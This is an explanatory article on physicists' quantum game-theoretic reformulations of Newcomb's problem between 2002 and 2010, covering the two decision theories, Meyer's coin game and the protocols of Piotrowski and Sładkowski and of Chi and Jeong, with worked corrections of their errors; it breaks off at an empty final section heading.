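# Quantum game-theoretic treatments of Newcomb's problem, 2002 to 2010

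## Newcomb's problem, the two decision theories and Meyer's quantum coin game

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent with given beliefs and desires ought to choose. A player may take one box or two, and a reliable forecaster has already filled the boxes according to its prediction of the player's choice. Plausible arguments support both choices, and philosophers have disagreed about them since 1969. Between 2002 and 2010, a few physicists and mathematicians reformulated the problem using quantum mechanics. Piotrowski and Sładkowski, and later Chi and Jeong, turned it into a quantum game and said that this removed the paradox. Cavalcanti used quantum correlations between distant particles to argue against one of the two main theories of rational choice. To follow this work, a reader needs to know the problem itself, the two theories, a little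 quantum mechanics, and a coin game that the mathematician David Meyer published in 1999.

### The boxes

William Newcomb, a theoretical physicist at the Lawrence Livermore Laboratory, devised the problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. A player can take two boxes or only the second. The first box holds $1,000, and the second holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A being called Predictor, whose forecasts of this player and many others have almost always been correct, put the million in the second box if it expected the player to take only that box, and left it empty if it expected the player to take both. The player knows all of this and chooses after Predictor has finished. Most later accounts make the first box transparent and the second opaque. Schmidtz and Wright (2008), in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, point out that both boxes were opaque in Nozick's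 version, which makes no difference to the structure of the problem.

| | Predictor forecast one-boxing | Predictor forecast two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxing (opaque box only) | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Two-boxing (both boxes) | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In his March 1974 *Scientific American* column, *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, Gardner printed Nozick's restatement of the two arguments. The dominance argument starts from the fact that the million is either already in the box or not. If it is there, two-boxing pays $1,001,000 and one-boxing pays $1,000,000. If it isn't, two-boxing pays $1,000 and one-boxing pays nothing. Either way, the player gets $1,000 more by taking both boxes, and so should take both.

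The rival argument asks what each choice can be expected to pay, given that the player makes it. Let p be the probability that Predictor's forecast matches the choice, and suppose it is the same for both choices. Then

expected payoff of one-boxing = 1,000,000p

expected payoff of two-boxing = 1,000p + 1,001,000(1 − p) = 1,001,000 − 1,000,000p

One-boxing comes out ahead when 2,000,000p exceeds 1,001,000, that is, when p exceeds 0.5005. So Predictor needn't be anything like infallible; it has only to do slightly better than a tossed coin. (The sum treats each extra dollar as equally valuable. A player who cares less about the later dollars will have a different threshold.)

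The usual argument works only if the accuracy p is the chance of a correct forecast given the player's choice, and everyone in this literature reads it that way. Schmidtz and Wright credit the philosopher Isaac Levi with observing that 90 percent accuracy could instead mean that 90 percent of the forecasts of each kind come true. Suppose Predictor makes 1,000 forecasts that are accurate in this second sense, and only ten of them are of one-boxing. Nine of those ten players take one box, but so do 99 of the other 990, so only nine of the 108 one-boxers, or one in twelve, find the million.

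Schmidtz and Wright also show that dominance depends on how one draws the table. If the columns are labelled "Predictor is right" and "Predictor is wrong", one-boxing pays $1,000,000 or $0, while two-boxing pays $1,000 or $1,001,000. Neither row is now better in both columns, so neither choice dominates, though the boxes and the money are the same. The two decision theories disagree about what should determine which table the player uses.

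Nozick added a rule that Predictor leaves the opaque box empty if it expects the player to choose by some random event. A player who decides by tossing a coin, quantum or otherwise, therefore can't count on getting the million half the time.

### Evidential and causal decision theory

Evidential decision theory (EDT) ranks acts by their expected payoff conditional on performing them. Richard Jeffrey gave it its standard form in 1965. For an act A and possible states of the world S₁, S₂ and so on,

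V(A) = Σ P(Sᵢ | A) × U(A and Sᵢ)

where P(Sᵢ | A) is the probability of the state given the act and U is the value of the outcome. At 90 percent accuracy one-boxing scores 0.9 × 1,000,000 = $900,000. Two-boxing scores 0.1 × 1,001,000 + 0.9 × 1,000 = $101,000. EDT recommends one box, and by a wide margin.

Causal decision theory (CDT) ranks acts by what they cause. Stalnaker (1980), in *Letter to David Lewis*, which he had written in May 1972 just after discovering Nozick's puzzle, proposed replacing the conditional probability with the probability of a conditional statement: "if I were to do A, S would be the case". In the notation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*,

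U(A) = Σ P(A > Sᵢ) × U(A and Sᵢ)

where A > Sᵢ abbreviates that statement. Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed the proposal in 1978. Brian Skyrms and David Lewis later reached the same verdict on Newcomb's problem without such conditionals, by averaging over the possible facts that the player cannot influence.

Predictor has already acted, so the probability q that the million is in the box is the same whichever act the player considers. One-boxing has an expected payoff of $1,000,000q, and two-boxing has an expected payoff $1,000 higher. The 90 percent figure affects only q. A player who is nearly sure of two-boxing should set q near 0.1, which gives about $100,000 for one-boxing and $101,000 for two-boxing. A player who is nearly sure of one-boxing should set q near 0.9, which gives about $900,000 and $901,000. CDT recommends two boxes in both cases. EDT in effect compares the $900,000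 for one-boxing with the $101,000 for two-boxing, and causal theorists object that no single player ever faces that choice.

Nozick argued that causation matters even when the money closely follows the correlation, using a case in which acting on the correlation looks absurd. A man knows that one of two men is his father. One of them carried a gene for a fatal disease, and the same gene disposes people to scholarship. The son would rather be an academic than a baseball player, but an academic career would be evidence that he has the gene, so he chooses baseball. Nozick called this reasoning "perfectly wild", since nothing the son does now can alter who his father was. Stalnaker likewise held that only "an ostrich" would count changing one's evidence, without changing the facts, as a reason to act. He accepted the consequence that a rational two-boxer should bet against finding the million.

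One-boxers reply that they end up with more money. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the causal theorist's answer that successful one-boxers had better options to begin with, because their opaque box was full, and that they took $1,000,000 when they could have had $1,001,000. The book also describes a friend who can see into the opaque box and wants the player to do well. This friend would advise taking both boxes whether the opaque box was full or empty.

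Some writers think a perfect Predictor ends the argument, because only two outcomes remain, a million for one-boxers and a thousand for two-boxers. Others, including Howard Sobel, deny that certainty changes anything. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they hold that a one-boxer who gets a million would still have done better by taking both boxes. A guaranteed correct forecast is therefore not enough for a quantum model to answer the causal theorist. The model must also specify how the contents of the box come to match the choice.

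### Qubits and what one can do to them

Physicists brought quantum mechanics into Newcomb's problem before quantum game theory existed. Mohan Kalelkar, a physicist at Columbia University, was one of the readers whose letters Gardner passed to Nozick. He attacked the premise that the million is already either in the box or not. In the two-slit experiment, Kalelkar wrote, it is false to say that an electron went through one slit or the other. He suggested that the box, too, might have only some amplitude for being full and some for being empty until somebody opens it. Nozick answered by supposing that the far side of the box is transparent and that someone has been staring into it for a week. The contents are then plainly definite, yet the player's decision seems to be the same.

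To see what an amplitude is, take the smallest quantum system, the qubit. Watrous (2025), in *Understanding Quantum Information and Computation*, introduces it as a bit that can be in a quantum state. It has two basis states, |0⟩ and |1⟩, and its general state is a superposition

α|0⟩ + β|1⟩, with |α|² + |β|² = 1

The amplitudes α and β may be negative or complex. Measuring the qubit yields 0 with probability |α|² and 1 with probability |β|². For the state 0.6|0⟩ + 0.8|1⟩, these probabilities are 0.36 and 0.64. The measurement leaves the qubit in the basis state that was observed, so a second measurement gives the same result. The same physics applies to Nozick's onlooker, who measures the box by looking at it.

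Between measurements, an isolated qubit changes only by unitary operations, which are reversible and keep the total probability at 1. The quantum versions of Newcomb's problem rely heavily on three of these operations.

The bit flip, X, swaps |0⟩ and |1⟩, so it turns 0.6|0⟩ + 0.8|1⟩ into 0.8|0⟩ + 0.6|1⟩. The phase flip, Z, leaves |0⟩ alone and changes the sign of |1⟩, giving 0.6|0⟩ − 0.8|1⟩. An immediate measurement can't detect the phase flip, since squaring removes the sign. The Hadamard transform, H, turns each basis state into an equal superposition:

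H|0⟩ = (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2, which physicists write |+⟩

H|1⟩ = (|0⟩ − |1⟩)/√2, which they write |−⟩

When measured directly, |+⟩ and |−⟩ both behave like a fair coin, but applying H again always returns |+⟩ to |0⟩ and |−⟩ to |1⟩. This happens because the two routes to |1⟩ have opposite amplitudes and cancel in the first case, as do the two routes to |0⟩ in the second. Ordinary randomness has no such cancellation, so shaking a coin a second time does not reliably return it to heads.

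A density operator describes a system whose state is known only with some probability. It is a matrix whose diagonal entries are the probabilities of the outcomes and whose off-diagonal entries contain the phase information. For |+⟩, all four entries are ½. For a qubit prepared as |0⟩ or |1⟩ by a coin toss, the diagonal entries are also ½, but the other two are zero. If the qubits are measured directly, both give 0 or 1 with equal probability. After a Hadamard transform, the qubit that began as |+⟩ gives 0 with certainty, whereas the coin-toss qubit still gives 0 or 1 with equal probability.

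### Meyer's coin game

Meyer's *Quantum strategies* takes its characters from the television series *Star Trek*. The powerful being Q offers to save Captain Picard's ship if Picard can beat him at a game. Picard puts a penny in a box, heads up. Q, then Picard, then Q again each choose whether to turn it over, without looking at it. If the penny is heads up when they open the box, Q wins.

With an ordinary penny, the game is fair. Any fixed plan can be beaten, but Picard can flip with probability ½, and Q can choose each of his four plans (flip or not, twice) with probability ¼. Neither can then gain by changing strategy alone, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium, and each player wins half the time. Q's second turn appears to give him no advantage. Picard agrees to play and loses, then insists on playing again and loses nine more games.

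Q has been treating the penny as a qubit, with heads as |0⟩ and tails as |1⟩. On the first turn he applies a Hadamard transform, which puts the penny in the state |+⟩. Picard's flip swaps |0⟩ and |1⟩, but |+⟩ contains them in equal amounts and with the same sign, so the swap leaves it exactly as it was. Q's second Hadamard transform then brings the penny back to heads:

Picard leaves the penny: |0⟩ → |+⟩ → |+⟩ → |0⟩

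Picard flips it: |0⟩ → |+⟩ → |+⟩ → |0⟩

Randomising does not help Picard, because both of his moves leave |+⟩ unchanged, and so does any mixture of them. Q wins with probability 1. Q needs both turns to do this. Meyer shows that if the game stopped after Picard's move, Q could do no better than an ordinary player.

A bit flip between two Hadamard transforms is equivalent to a phase flip (HXH = Z), which leaves |0⟩ unchanged and changes only the overall sign of |1⟩. No measurement can detect that sign, so Q's strategy returns the penny to its starting face, heads or tails, whatever Picard does in between.

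Q's advantage depends on the limits placed on Picard. *Quantum strategies* gives Q every unitary operation but gives Picard only "flip" and "don't flip". If Picard could also apply a phase flip, he could turn |+⟩ into |−⟩, which Q's second Hadamard transform would carry to tails, and Picard would win. Meyer proves that when both players may use any single unitary operation at each turn, the game has no equilibrium, because whoever is losing can always find a reply to the other's plan. If they may also randomise over such operations, an equilibrium exists and the game is fair. Picard can choose with equal probability among doing nothing, a bit flip, a phase flip and both flips, which reduces the penny to an even mixture of heads and tails that no last move by Q can improve. Looking at the penny would also help Picard, since it would leave the penny definitely heads or tails, and Q's last transform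 would then give only even odds. Meyer's result demonstrates the value of having moves that one's opponent lacks. Picard's calculation of the odds would be correct if Q, too, could only flip the penny or leave it alone.

Meyer had practical reasons for studying quantum games. By the late 1990s physicists knew that quantum systems could factor numbers faster than any known classical method, distribute secret keys more securely, and complete some shared tasks with less communication. Cryptography resembles a contest between players, and games, like algorithms, can be drawn as branching trees. Meyer interpreted Picard as the "oracle" in a quantum search problem, the black box that an algorithm queries, and hoped that games would suggest new algorithms. He conceded that nobody could play with a real penny because its surroundings would destroy the superposition at once, but laboratories had already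 demonstrated the necessary operations on trapped ions and in magnetic resonance machines.

The method was also easy to apply to other games. A physicist could take a well-known game, replace the choices with qubits and the moves with unitary operations, and see whether the solution changed. Other physicists did this with the prisoner's dilemma at about the same time. Newcomb's problem already had a closed box and a player with superhuman powers, and in 2002 Piotrowski and Sładkowski gave Q's two moves to Predictor.

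## Piotrowski and Sładkowski's solution, 2002 to 2005

In *Quantum solution to the Newcomb's paradox*, Piotrowski and Sładkowski (2002) argued that Predictor can play its part without foreknowledge. It has to find out what the player intends and then prevent the player from profiting from a change of mind. They argued that quantum mechanics makes both possible and leaves the player's free will intact. Their Predictor uses the same pair of Hadamard transforms that Q used to beat Picard in Meyer's coin game.

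### The protocol

The game has two qubits. The player's qubit is |0⟩ for two-boxing and |1⟩ for one-boxing, and the predictor's is |0⟩ for an empty opaque box and |1⟩ for a full one. Piotrowski and Sładkowski call the player's initial intention a strategy and the later operation that keeps or changes it a tactic.

1. The player intends two-boxing with probability v and one-boxing with probability 1 − v. Predictor discovers the intention and prepares the box to match, so the two qubits start as |0⟩|0⟩ or as |1⟩|1⟩.
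2. Predictor applies a Hadamard transform to the player's qubit.
3. The player applies a bit flip with probability w, and otherwise does nothing.
4. Predictor applies a second Hadamard transform to the player's qubit, and a measurement then settles which boxes the player takes.

No step after the first acts on the box. Its contents are as definite as in Nozick's story, and only the player's qubit goes into superposition.

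Density operators show why the flip in step 3 achieves nothing. After step 2, with a semicolon between rows, the one for the player's qubit is

½ [1 1; 1 1] if the player intended two-boxing

½ [1 −1; −1 1] if the player intended one-boxing

A bit flip turns a density operator ρ into XρX, which exchanges its rows and then its columns. Both matrices survive this unchanged. A player who flips with probability w produces the mixture wXρX + (1 − w)ρ, which is just ρ again, whatever w is. The second Hadamard transform then brings the qubit back to the original intention, and the player's expected payoff is

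1,000v + 1,000,000(1 − v)

Each percentage point of intended two-boxing costs the player $9,990, so the best plan is to intend one-boxing with certainty.

In describing this result, Piotrowski and Sładkowski mistakenly wrote that the player who intends two-boxing gets nothing. Their own final state for that player is |0⟩|0⟩, two-boxing with an empty opaque box, so the player gets the $1,000 in the other box. The player gets nothing only in |1⟩|0⟩, one-boxing with an empty box, and the protocol never produces that state. The mistake doesn't affect the advice to the player.

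### Free will and the two decision theories

The player can choose whether to flip, but flipping does not change how many boxes they take. Someone who intends to take one box, then changes their mind and flips, still takes one box. If the player has any freedom that matters, it lies in forming the intention, which happens before Predictor acts.

This order of events removes the disagreement between CDT and EDT. The player's intention causes the contents of the box, because Predictor reads it and acts on it. It also causes the final choice, because the Hadamard transforms cancel the effect of whatever happens between them. Under CDT, an intention to one-box is therefore worth $1,000,000 and an intention to two-box is worth $1,000. EDT gives the same figures, since the payoffs conditional on each intention are the same. Once the intention is set, both theories rank flipping and not flipping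 equally. A causal theorist can accept all of this and still recommend two-boxing in Newcomb's original problem, where the player can choose to take the second box after Predictor has finished.

The same distinction came up in 2005 on the blog of the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. A commenter named Robin wrote that a person standing in front of the boxes does better to open both, but that just before the box-filler gathers its last data, it is better to be someone who will later open one. Aaronson, in *Dude, it's like you read my mind*, replied that the problem is strange because it treats those two moments as identical. Piotrowski and Sładkowski separate the two moments again, and give Predictor a device that disables the choice made at the later one.

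### Letting the player use a phase flip

The protocol gives Predictor a quantum operation and restricts the player to bit flips. Suppose the player may use a phase flip as well. A player who intends one-boxing, and so has a full box, then has these two options:

No move: |1⟩ → |−⟩ → |−⟩ → |1⟩

Phase flip: |1⟩ → |−⟩ → |+⟩ → |0⟩

With the phase flip, the player takes both boxes when the opaque box is full and receives $1,001,000, the outcome that Predictor was supposed to prevent. The calculation uses the paper's rules and payoffs, adding only one more move for the player.

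| Intention | Player's move | Payoff without the Hadamard transforms | Payoff with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxing (full box) | None | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| One-boxing (full box) | Bit flip | $1,001,000 | $1,000,000 |
| One-boxing (full box) | Phase flip | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Two-boxing (empty box) | None | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Two-boxing (empty box) | Bit flip | $0 | $1,000 |
| Two-boxing (empty box) | Phase flip | $1,000 | $0 |

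The Hadamard transforms swap the roles of the two flips, so the flip that the rules allow no longer changes the outcome. The player could still change it with the other flip, but the rules forbid that one.

Predictor has no good way to counter a player who can use both flips. Unitary operations are reversible, so none of them can turn two different states of the player's qubit into the same state. Predictor could replace the player's qubit with a fresh one, but then it would be choosing for the player. It could also find out in advance whether the player will use a phase flip, but the protocol was meant to make such foreknowledge unnecessary.

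Neither a phase flip nor a Hadamard transform corresponds to anything in ordinary deliberation, where a person can only keep or change a decision. Predictor nevertheless performs two Hadamard transforms on the player's intention, so the lack of an ordinary counterpart is a weak defence of the restriction. In 2004, Miakisz, Piotrowski and Sładkowski described in *Quantization of Games* how to turn a classical game into a quantum one. Their later rules are less restrictive, allowing arbitrary unitary operations provided that the basic features of the original game survive. That condition might exclude the phase flip, but this would need to be argued.

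The nearest published criticism is more general. In *Quantum Solution to the Extended Newcomb's Paradox*, Chi and Jeong object that the set-up of Newcomb's problem is unfair, including the strategies open to each side. They let both sides use the same quantum strategy.

### Reading an intention without copying it

In step 1, Predictor has to learn the intention without changing it. The no-cloning theorem seems to rule this out, since it implies that no physical process can copy an unknown quantum state. Piotrowski and Sładkowski suggested that Predictor could use quantum teleportation to get around the theorem.

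The theorem has a short proof. Suppose that a device copies |0⟩ and |1⟩ perfectly onto a blank qubit. Quantum operations are linear, so when the device receives α|0⟩ + β|1⟩ it must produce α|0⟩|0⟩ + β|1⟩|1⟩. Two independent copies would also contain the terms |0⟩|1⟩ and |1⟩|0⟩, so the device has failed to clone the state. Teleportation can't make a copy either. It sends a quantum state to a distant receiver using ordinary bits and a pair of entangled qubits shared in advance. Aaronson (2013) explains in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* that the sender has to make a measurement that destroys the original state, and that if the original survived, teleportation would itself violate the theorem. Predictor could teleport the player's intention to itself, but the player would no longer have it.

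The 2002 game doesn't require cloning, because the player's intention is either |0⟩ or |1⟩, and a predictor can read an ordinary bit without disturbing it. Prediction also works for a superposed intention. Suppose the failed cloning device above prepares the box, so that the two qubits start in the entangled state α|0⟩|0⟩ + β|1⟩|1⟩. If the player does nothing, the protocol returns the same state. If the player flips, the second term changes sign, which a measurement of the two qubits can't detect. The box matches the choice in both cases, and the expected payoff is the one above with v = |α|².

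Aaronson regards it as an open scientific question whether no-cloning limits the prediction of real people. It might, because an outsider may be unable to learn the quantum state of a brain without destroying it. For this to limit prediction, some human decisions would have to depend on microscopic details that leave no readable trace beforehand, and nobody knows whether any do. Aaronson's argument doesn't rest on the randomness of quantum measurement. Anyone who knew the state could calculate the probability of each choice, and he thinks that knowing these probabilities would threaten free will as much as predicting the choices with certainty.

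Probabilities are enough to create Newcomb's problem. On his blog, Aaronson considered a player who takes one box with probability p and a Predictor that knows p but not how the decision will fall. Predictor fills the box with the same probability p. The expected payoff is

1,000,000p² + 1,001,000p(1 − p) + 1,000(1 − p)² = 1,000,000p + 1,000(1 − p)

This is Piotrowski and Sładkowski's formula with p = 1 − v, and Aaronson reached it without any quantum operations. The two formulas agree because the average payoff depends only on how often the box is full and how often the player takes both boxes, not on whether the two events coincide.

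A perfect Predictor is harder to achieve. The website Constructor Theory, devoted to a research programme in physics, gives the example of an automaton that chooses its boxes by measuring a qubit in superposition, whose choice could not be forecast perfectly without violating quantum mechanics. But the paradox needs an accuracy of only 50.05 percent. Aaronson reports that brain scans have predicted which of two buttons a person would press about 60 percent of the time, at least four seconds ahead. A simple program he wrote reached about 70 percent by looking for patterns in people's earlier key presses. Both exceeded the required accuracy by ordinary means, although pressing buttons for no reward is very different from deliberating over a million dollars.

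### The market version

Piotrowski and Sładkowski also offered an interpretation in terms of their quantum market games. Their 2005 paper *Quantum Games and Programmable Quantum Systems* describes a trader's demand and supply in these games as conjugate quantities, like the position and momentum of a particle, so a strategy that is definite about one is indefinite about the other.

For a qubit, the strategy becomes |0⟩ + z|1⟩, where z is a complex number and one divides by the length of the vector to get probabilities. A direct measurement decides how many boxes the player takes. The contents of the opaque box depend on the same strategy after a Hadamard transform, which replaces z with (1 − z)/(1 + z). The expected payoff is then

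[1,000 + 500,000|1 − z|²] / (1 + |z|²)

| Strategy | Chance that the box is full | Chance of taking both boxes | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| z = −1 | 1 | ½ | $1,000,500 |
| z = 1 | 0 | ½ | $500 |
| Pure two-boxing (z = 0) | ½ | 1 | $501,000 |
| Pure one-boxing (z → ∞) | ½ | 0 | $500,000 |

The last two rows show that pure two-boxing pays exactly $1,000 more than pure one-boxing, as the dominance argument implies. This contradicts Piotrowski and Sładkowski's remark that two-boxing pays no more. This Predictor cannot distinguish a definite intention to take one box from a definite intention to take both, so the opaque box is full half the time in either case. At 50 percent accuracy, EDT also recommends two-boxing.

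In the first two rows, both players take one box half the time and two boxes half the time. They differ only in the sign of one amplitude, yet one always finds the million and the other never does. No strategy beats z = −1 by more than about 25 cents, so getting the sign right matters far more than the number of boxes taken. This Predictor isn't responding to the player's choice of boxes. Nozick's rule against players who decide at random would also leave the box empty in both cases.

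### The circuit version

In 2004 Miakisz and colleagues redrew the solution as a quantum circuit. They attribute the rival arguments to two players. A man reasons that Omega, their name for Predictor, knows what he will do, so he takes one box. A woman reasons that she obviously wants only the opaque box, that Omega has therefore filled it, and that she may as well take both. She is an odd example of a two-boxer because she first intends to take one box and then switches, whereas a causal theorist can intend from the start to take both and expects the opaque box to be empty.

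The upper qubit of the circuit holds the player's tactic, |1⟩ for the man's and |0⟩ for the woman's. The lower qubit starts as |0⟩ and serves as a measuring device. A controlled-NOT gate, which Piotrowski and Sładkowski call an alliance, flips the lower qubit if the upper one is |1⟩ and leaves it alone otherwise. The lower qubit then matches the upper one, so reading it reveals the tactic.

To neutralise the woman's tactic by classical means, Omega can install a breaker, a switch that flips the lower qubit if and only if the player adopts that tactic. If the breaker comes after the controlled-NOT gate, Omega is responding to a choice the player has already made, which Piotrowski and Sładkowski call cheating. If it comes before the gate, Omega must be able to foretell the future.

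The quantum circuit replaces the breaker with two Hadamard gates on the lower qubit, one on each side of the controlled-NOT. The gates are present whatever the player does, so Omega does not need to look at the player's choice, either early or late. As in Meyer's game, a flip between the two Hadamard gates has no visible effect, and the lower qubit is measured as |0⟩ for both tactics. Piotrowski and Sładkowski call the pair of gates a "qutrojan", short for quantum Trojan horse, because it jams the player's tactics.

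The qutrojan also stops the lower qubit from registering the player's choice. Inconsistent labels make it hard to say what the players end up doing. The lower |0⟩ stands for one-boxing at the start of the circuit but for opening both boxes at the end, so the qutrojan turns everybody into a one-boxer on the first reading and a two-boxer on the second. The paper is also inconsistent about the classical breaker, which acts on |0⟩ in the text and on |1⟩ in the caption to the diagram. Both versions cancel the effect of the tactic, but they leave the lower qubit in opposite states. Piotrowski and Sładkowski repeated the passage almost word for word in 2005, including the conflicting labels.

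### Grabbe's retelling

The economist J. Orlin Grabbe's *An Introduction to Quantum Game Theory* (2005), written for economists who knew little physics, explains the original protocol more clearly but also changes it. Grabbe reverses the 2002 labels, so that |0⟩ means one-boxing for the player and a full box for the superior being. More importantly, in his first step the superior being decides whether to fill the box, and that decision sets the starting state of both qubits, including the player's. The Hadamard transforms then ensure that the player's final choice matches that decision. Grabbe concludes that the superior being "induced" the player to confirm its prediction and did not need to be omniscient.

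That is a fair description of his game, but it drops the claim about free will. In 2002 the player's intention determined the contents of the box, whereas here the superior being determines both the contents and what the player does about them. Neither CDT nor EDT gives a reason to choose one move over another, because none of the player's available moves affects the payoff or provides evidence about it.

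Grabbe's algebra also contains an error where the player randomises. He represents a flip with probability w by the operator wX + (1 − w)I, where I means doing nothing, and applies it directly to the amplitudes. For a full box this happens to give the right answer. For an empty box it gives (1 − 2w)|1⟩|1⟩, and Grabbe says that the player maximises this value by setting w = 0. But the probabilities in that state should add up to 1, and they add up to (1 − 2w)², which is one quarter at w = ¼ and zero at w = ½. The probabilities w and 1 − w have to weight density operators, as they do in the 2002 calculation. The final state is then |1⟩|1⟩ for every w, so the player always takes both boxes and gets $1,000.

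## Chi and Jeong's version: Newcomb's problem as a quantum prisoner's dilemma

In 2005, Chi and Jeong, at Seoul National University, proposed making the contest fairer by treating Predictor as a second player with its own payoffs. They solved the resulting game as a quantum prisoner's dilemma and concluded that Newcomb's paradox is not a paradox when the situation is fair.

### Payoffs for Predictor

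In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. A player scores more by defecting whatever the other does, so the only Nash equilibrium is mutual defection, although both players would prefer mutual cooperation.

Chi and Jeong match one-boxing with cooperation and two-boxing with defection. They write the player's payoffs as α, β, γ and δ, and give Predictor the same payoffs with β and δ swapped.

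| | Predictor forecasts one-boxing | Predictor forecasts two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxing | Both get α = $1,000,000 | Player gets δ = $0, Predictor gets β = $1,001,000 |
| Two-boxing | Player gets β = $1,001,000, Predictor gets δ = $0 | Both get γ = $1,000 |

Two-boxing is now dominant for the player, and forecasting two-boxing is dominant for Predictor. The classical equilibrium pays each of them $1,000.

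Chi and Jeong also consider a penalty, because a player who can never lose money has nothing to fear from trying to cheat. They set δ, the payoff for taking one box and finding it empty, to −β, a loss of $1,001,000. The player who outwits Predictor still gets β. When the box is empty, the penalty raises the advantage of taking both boxes from $1,000 to $1,002,000, so it only strengthens the case for two-boxing.

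### The quantum prisoner's dilemma

The quantum part of the proposal comes from Eisert, Wilkens and Lewenstein, who published *Quantum Games and Quantum Strategies* in 1999. Their scheme is still the standard one, according to *Quantum game theory for 2×2 games* (2026). In Chi and Jeong's version, the first qubit represents the player's choice and the second represents Predictor's forecast. For both qubits, |0⟩ stands for one-boxing and |1⟩ for two-boxing, the reverse of the labels used in 2002.

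1. A referee prepares |00⟩ and applies an entangling operation J, which produces (|00⟩ − i|11⟩)/√2.
2. The player and Predictor each apply an operation to their own qubit, without knowing what the other has done.
3. The referee applies J†, the operation that undoes J.
4. The referee measures both qubits and pays out according to the table.

Physicists write the bit flip as σx and the phase flip as σz. A third operation, σy, amounts to doing both, apart from a phase that no measurement can detect. Chi and Jeong build their entangling operation from it:

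J = (I ⊗ I + i σy ⊗ σy)/√2

Here I means doing nothing, and ⊗ joins an operation on the first qubit to one on the second. If neither side does anything, step 3 undoes step 1 and the result is |00⟩. Applying σy to a side's qubit changes that qubit's final value from 0 to 1, so doing nothing amounts to one-boxing and applying σy amounts to two-boxing. If both sides use only these two moves, the game is the classical one.

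If both sides use the phase flip, their two minus signs cancel on |11⟩, the entangled state stays the same, and the referee again measures |00⟩. In the prisoner's dilemma, this gives both players a payoff of 3. Eisert and colleagues found that neither player could then gain by switching to any other move in their model, so the players escape the dilemma.

With Newcomb's payoffs, if both players apply a phase flip, the payoff is α, or $1,000,000. Chi and Jeong call this pair of moves the new equilibrium. Their printed formula for this case has σx where the text says σz, but two bit flips would give |11⟩ and only $1,000. They also find that if both players apply a Hadamard transform, all four outcomes are equally likely and the average payoff is $500,500. Predictor's forecast is then right only half the time, just below the accuracy threshold for one-boxing.

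Chi and Jeong try to recover the Hadamard result for a player who one-boxes with probability p. Their formula is ¼[α + (2p − 1)(β + δ) + γ], but the four weights sum to p instead of 1, and two of them are negative when p is below ½. The factor 2p − 1 comes from the off-diagonal entries of a density operator, which are not probabilities.

### A bit flip against a phase flip

Chi and Jeong's list of moves includes the Hadamard transform and all three σ operations. So suppose that Predictor uses the phase flip, as the proposed equilibrium requires, and the player answers with a bit flip:

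After step 1: (|00⟩ − i|11⟩)/√2

After step 2: (|10⟩ + i|01⟩)/√2

After step 3: |10⟩

The state after step 2 is J|10⟩, so J† turns it back into |10⟩. The player takes both boxes, finds the million and gets $1,001,000. Mutual phase flips are therefore not an equilibrium. Mutual Hadamard transforms are not an equilibrium either, because a player who responds to Predictor's Hadamard transform with a bit flip gets β or γ with equal probability, for an average of $501,000.

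The same calculation for every pair of the simpler moves gives the player these payoffs:

| Player's move | Predictor does nothing | Predictor: bit flip (σx) | Predictor: both flips (σy) | Predictor: phase flip (σz) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Bit flip (σx) | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Both flips (σy) | $1,001,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $0 |
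| Phase flip (σz) | $1,000 | $0 | $1,001,000 | $1,000,000 |

Every row and every column contains each payoff once, so the player has a reply worth $1,001,000 to any move by Predictor, and Predictor can always reply in a way that leaves the player with nothing. If the player answers Predictor's phase flip with a bit flip, Predictor should do nothing. The player should then use both flips, and Predictor should return to the phase flip, which restarts the cycle.

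Benjamin and Hayden (2001) had already found this flaw in the original scheme. In their *Comment on "Quantum Games and Quantum Strategies"*, they pointed out that Eisert and colleagues had restricted the players to operations of the form

U(θ, φ) = [e^(iφ) cos(θ/2), sin(θ/2); −sin(θ/2), e^(−iφ) cos(θ/2)]

with θ between 0 and π and φ between 0 and π/2. This set contains the phase flip and σy but not the bit flip, even though a player could produce a bit flip by performing those two in succession. Benjamin and Hayden doubted that any reasonable physical constraint would forbid the combination while allowing its parts. They named the bit flip as the ideal reply to the phase flip.

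They also proved the general result that no pair of definite moves is an equilibrium when every unitary move is available. On a maximally entangled pair, anything one player does to one qubit has the same effect as some operation on the other qubit, so the opponent can cancel it and impose the outcome they prefer. An equilibrium does exist if both players choose their operations at random. Each then expects the plain average of the four payoffs, which is 2.25 in the prisoner's dilemma and $500,500 in Newcomb's problem. Chi and Jeong's Hadamard figure is therefore correct for the unrestricted game, but they attributed it to the wrong strategies.

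Chi and Jeong cite Benjamin and Hayden's comment without answering it. They could save their main equilibrium by accepting the restriction. Against Predictor's phase flip, a player limited to U(θ, φ) expects

cos²(θ/2) × (1,000,000 sin²φ + 1,000 cos²φ)

which is never more than $1,000,000. But the restricted set excludes the Hadamard transform as well as the bit flip, so half of their results would go. It would also be a strange restriction for Newcomb's problem, since the bit flip had stood for a change of mind in the 2002 game.

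Eisert and colleagues accepted Benjamin and Hayden's mathematics. According to the thesis *Investigations in quantum games using EPR-type set-ups*, they replied that they had needed only one set of strategies for which the dilemma disappears, and had never claimed that it disappears for every set. That is a fair defence of an existence claim, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know what to do in Newcomb's problem.

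Flitney and Hollenberg, in *Nash equilibria in quantum games with generalized two-parameter strategies*, showed how much the equilibria depend on the set of allowed moves. In one of their games, Alice wants to go to the opera, Bob wants to watch television, and both would rather be together than apart. The game is symmetric between the players, yet under the usual restriction its only equilibrium favours Bob. A different and equally plausible restriction gives one that favours Alice. They concluded that the new equilibria were artefacts of the chosen moves. In 2026 Iqbal and Abbott, in *Evolutionary stability and payoff equivalence in an Eisert–Wilkens–Lewenstein quantum game*, extended the point to populations by showing that a strategy that resists every rare mutant under the restriction may not do so when all unitary moves are available.

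### Is it still Newcomb's problem?

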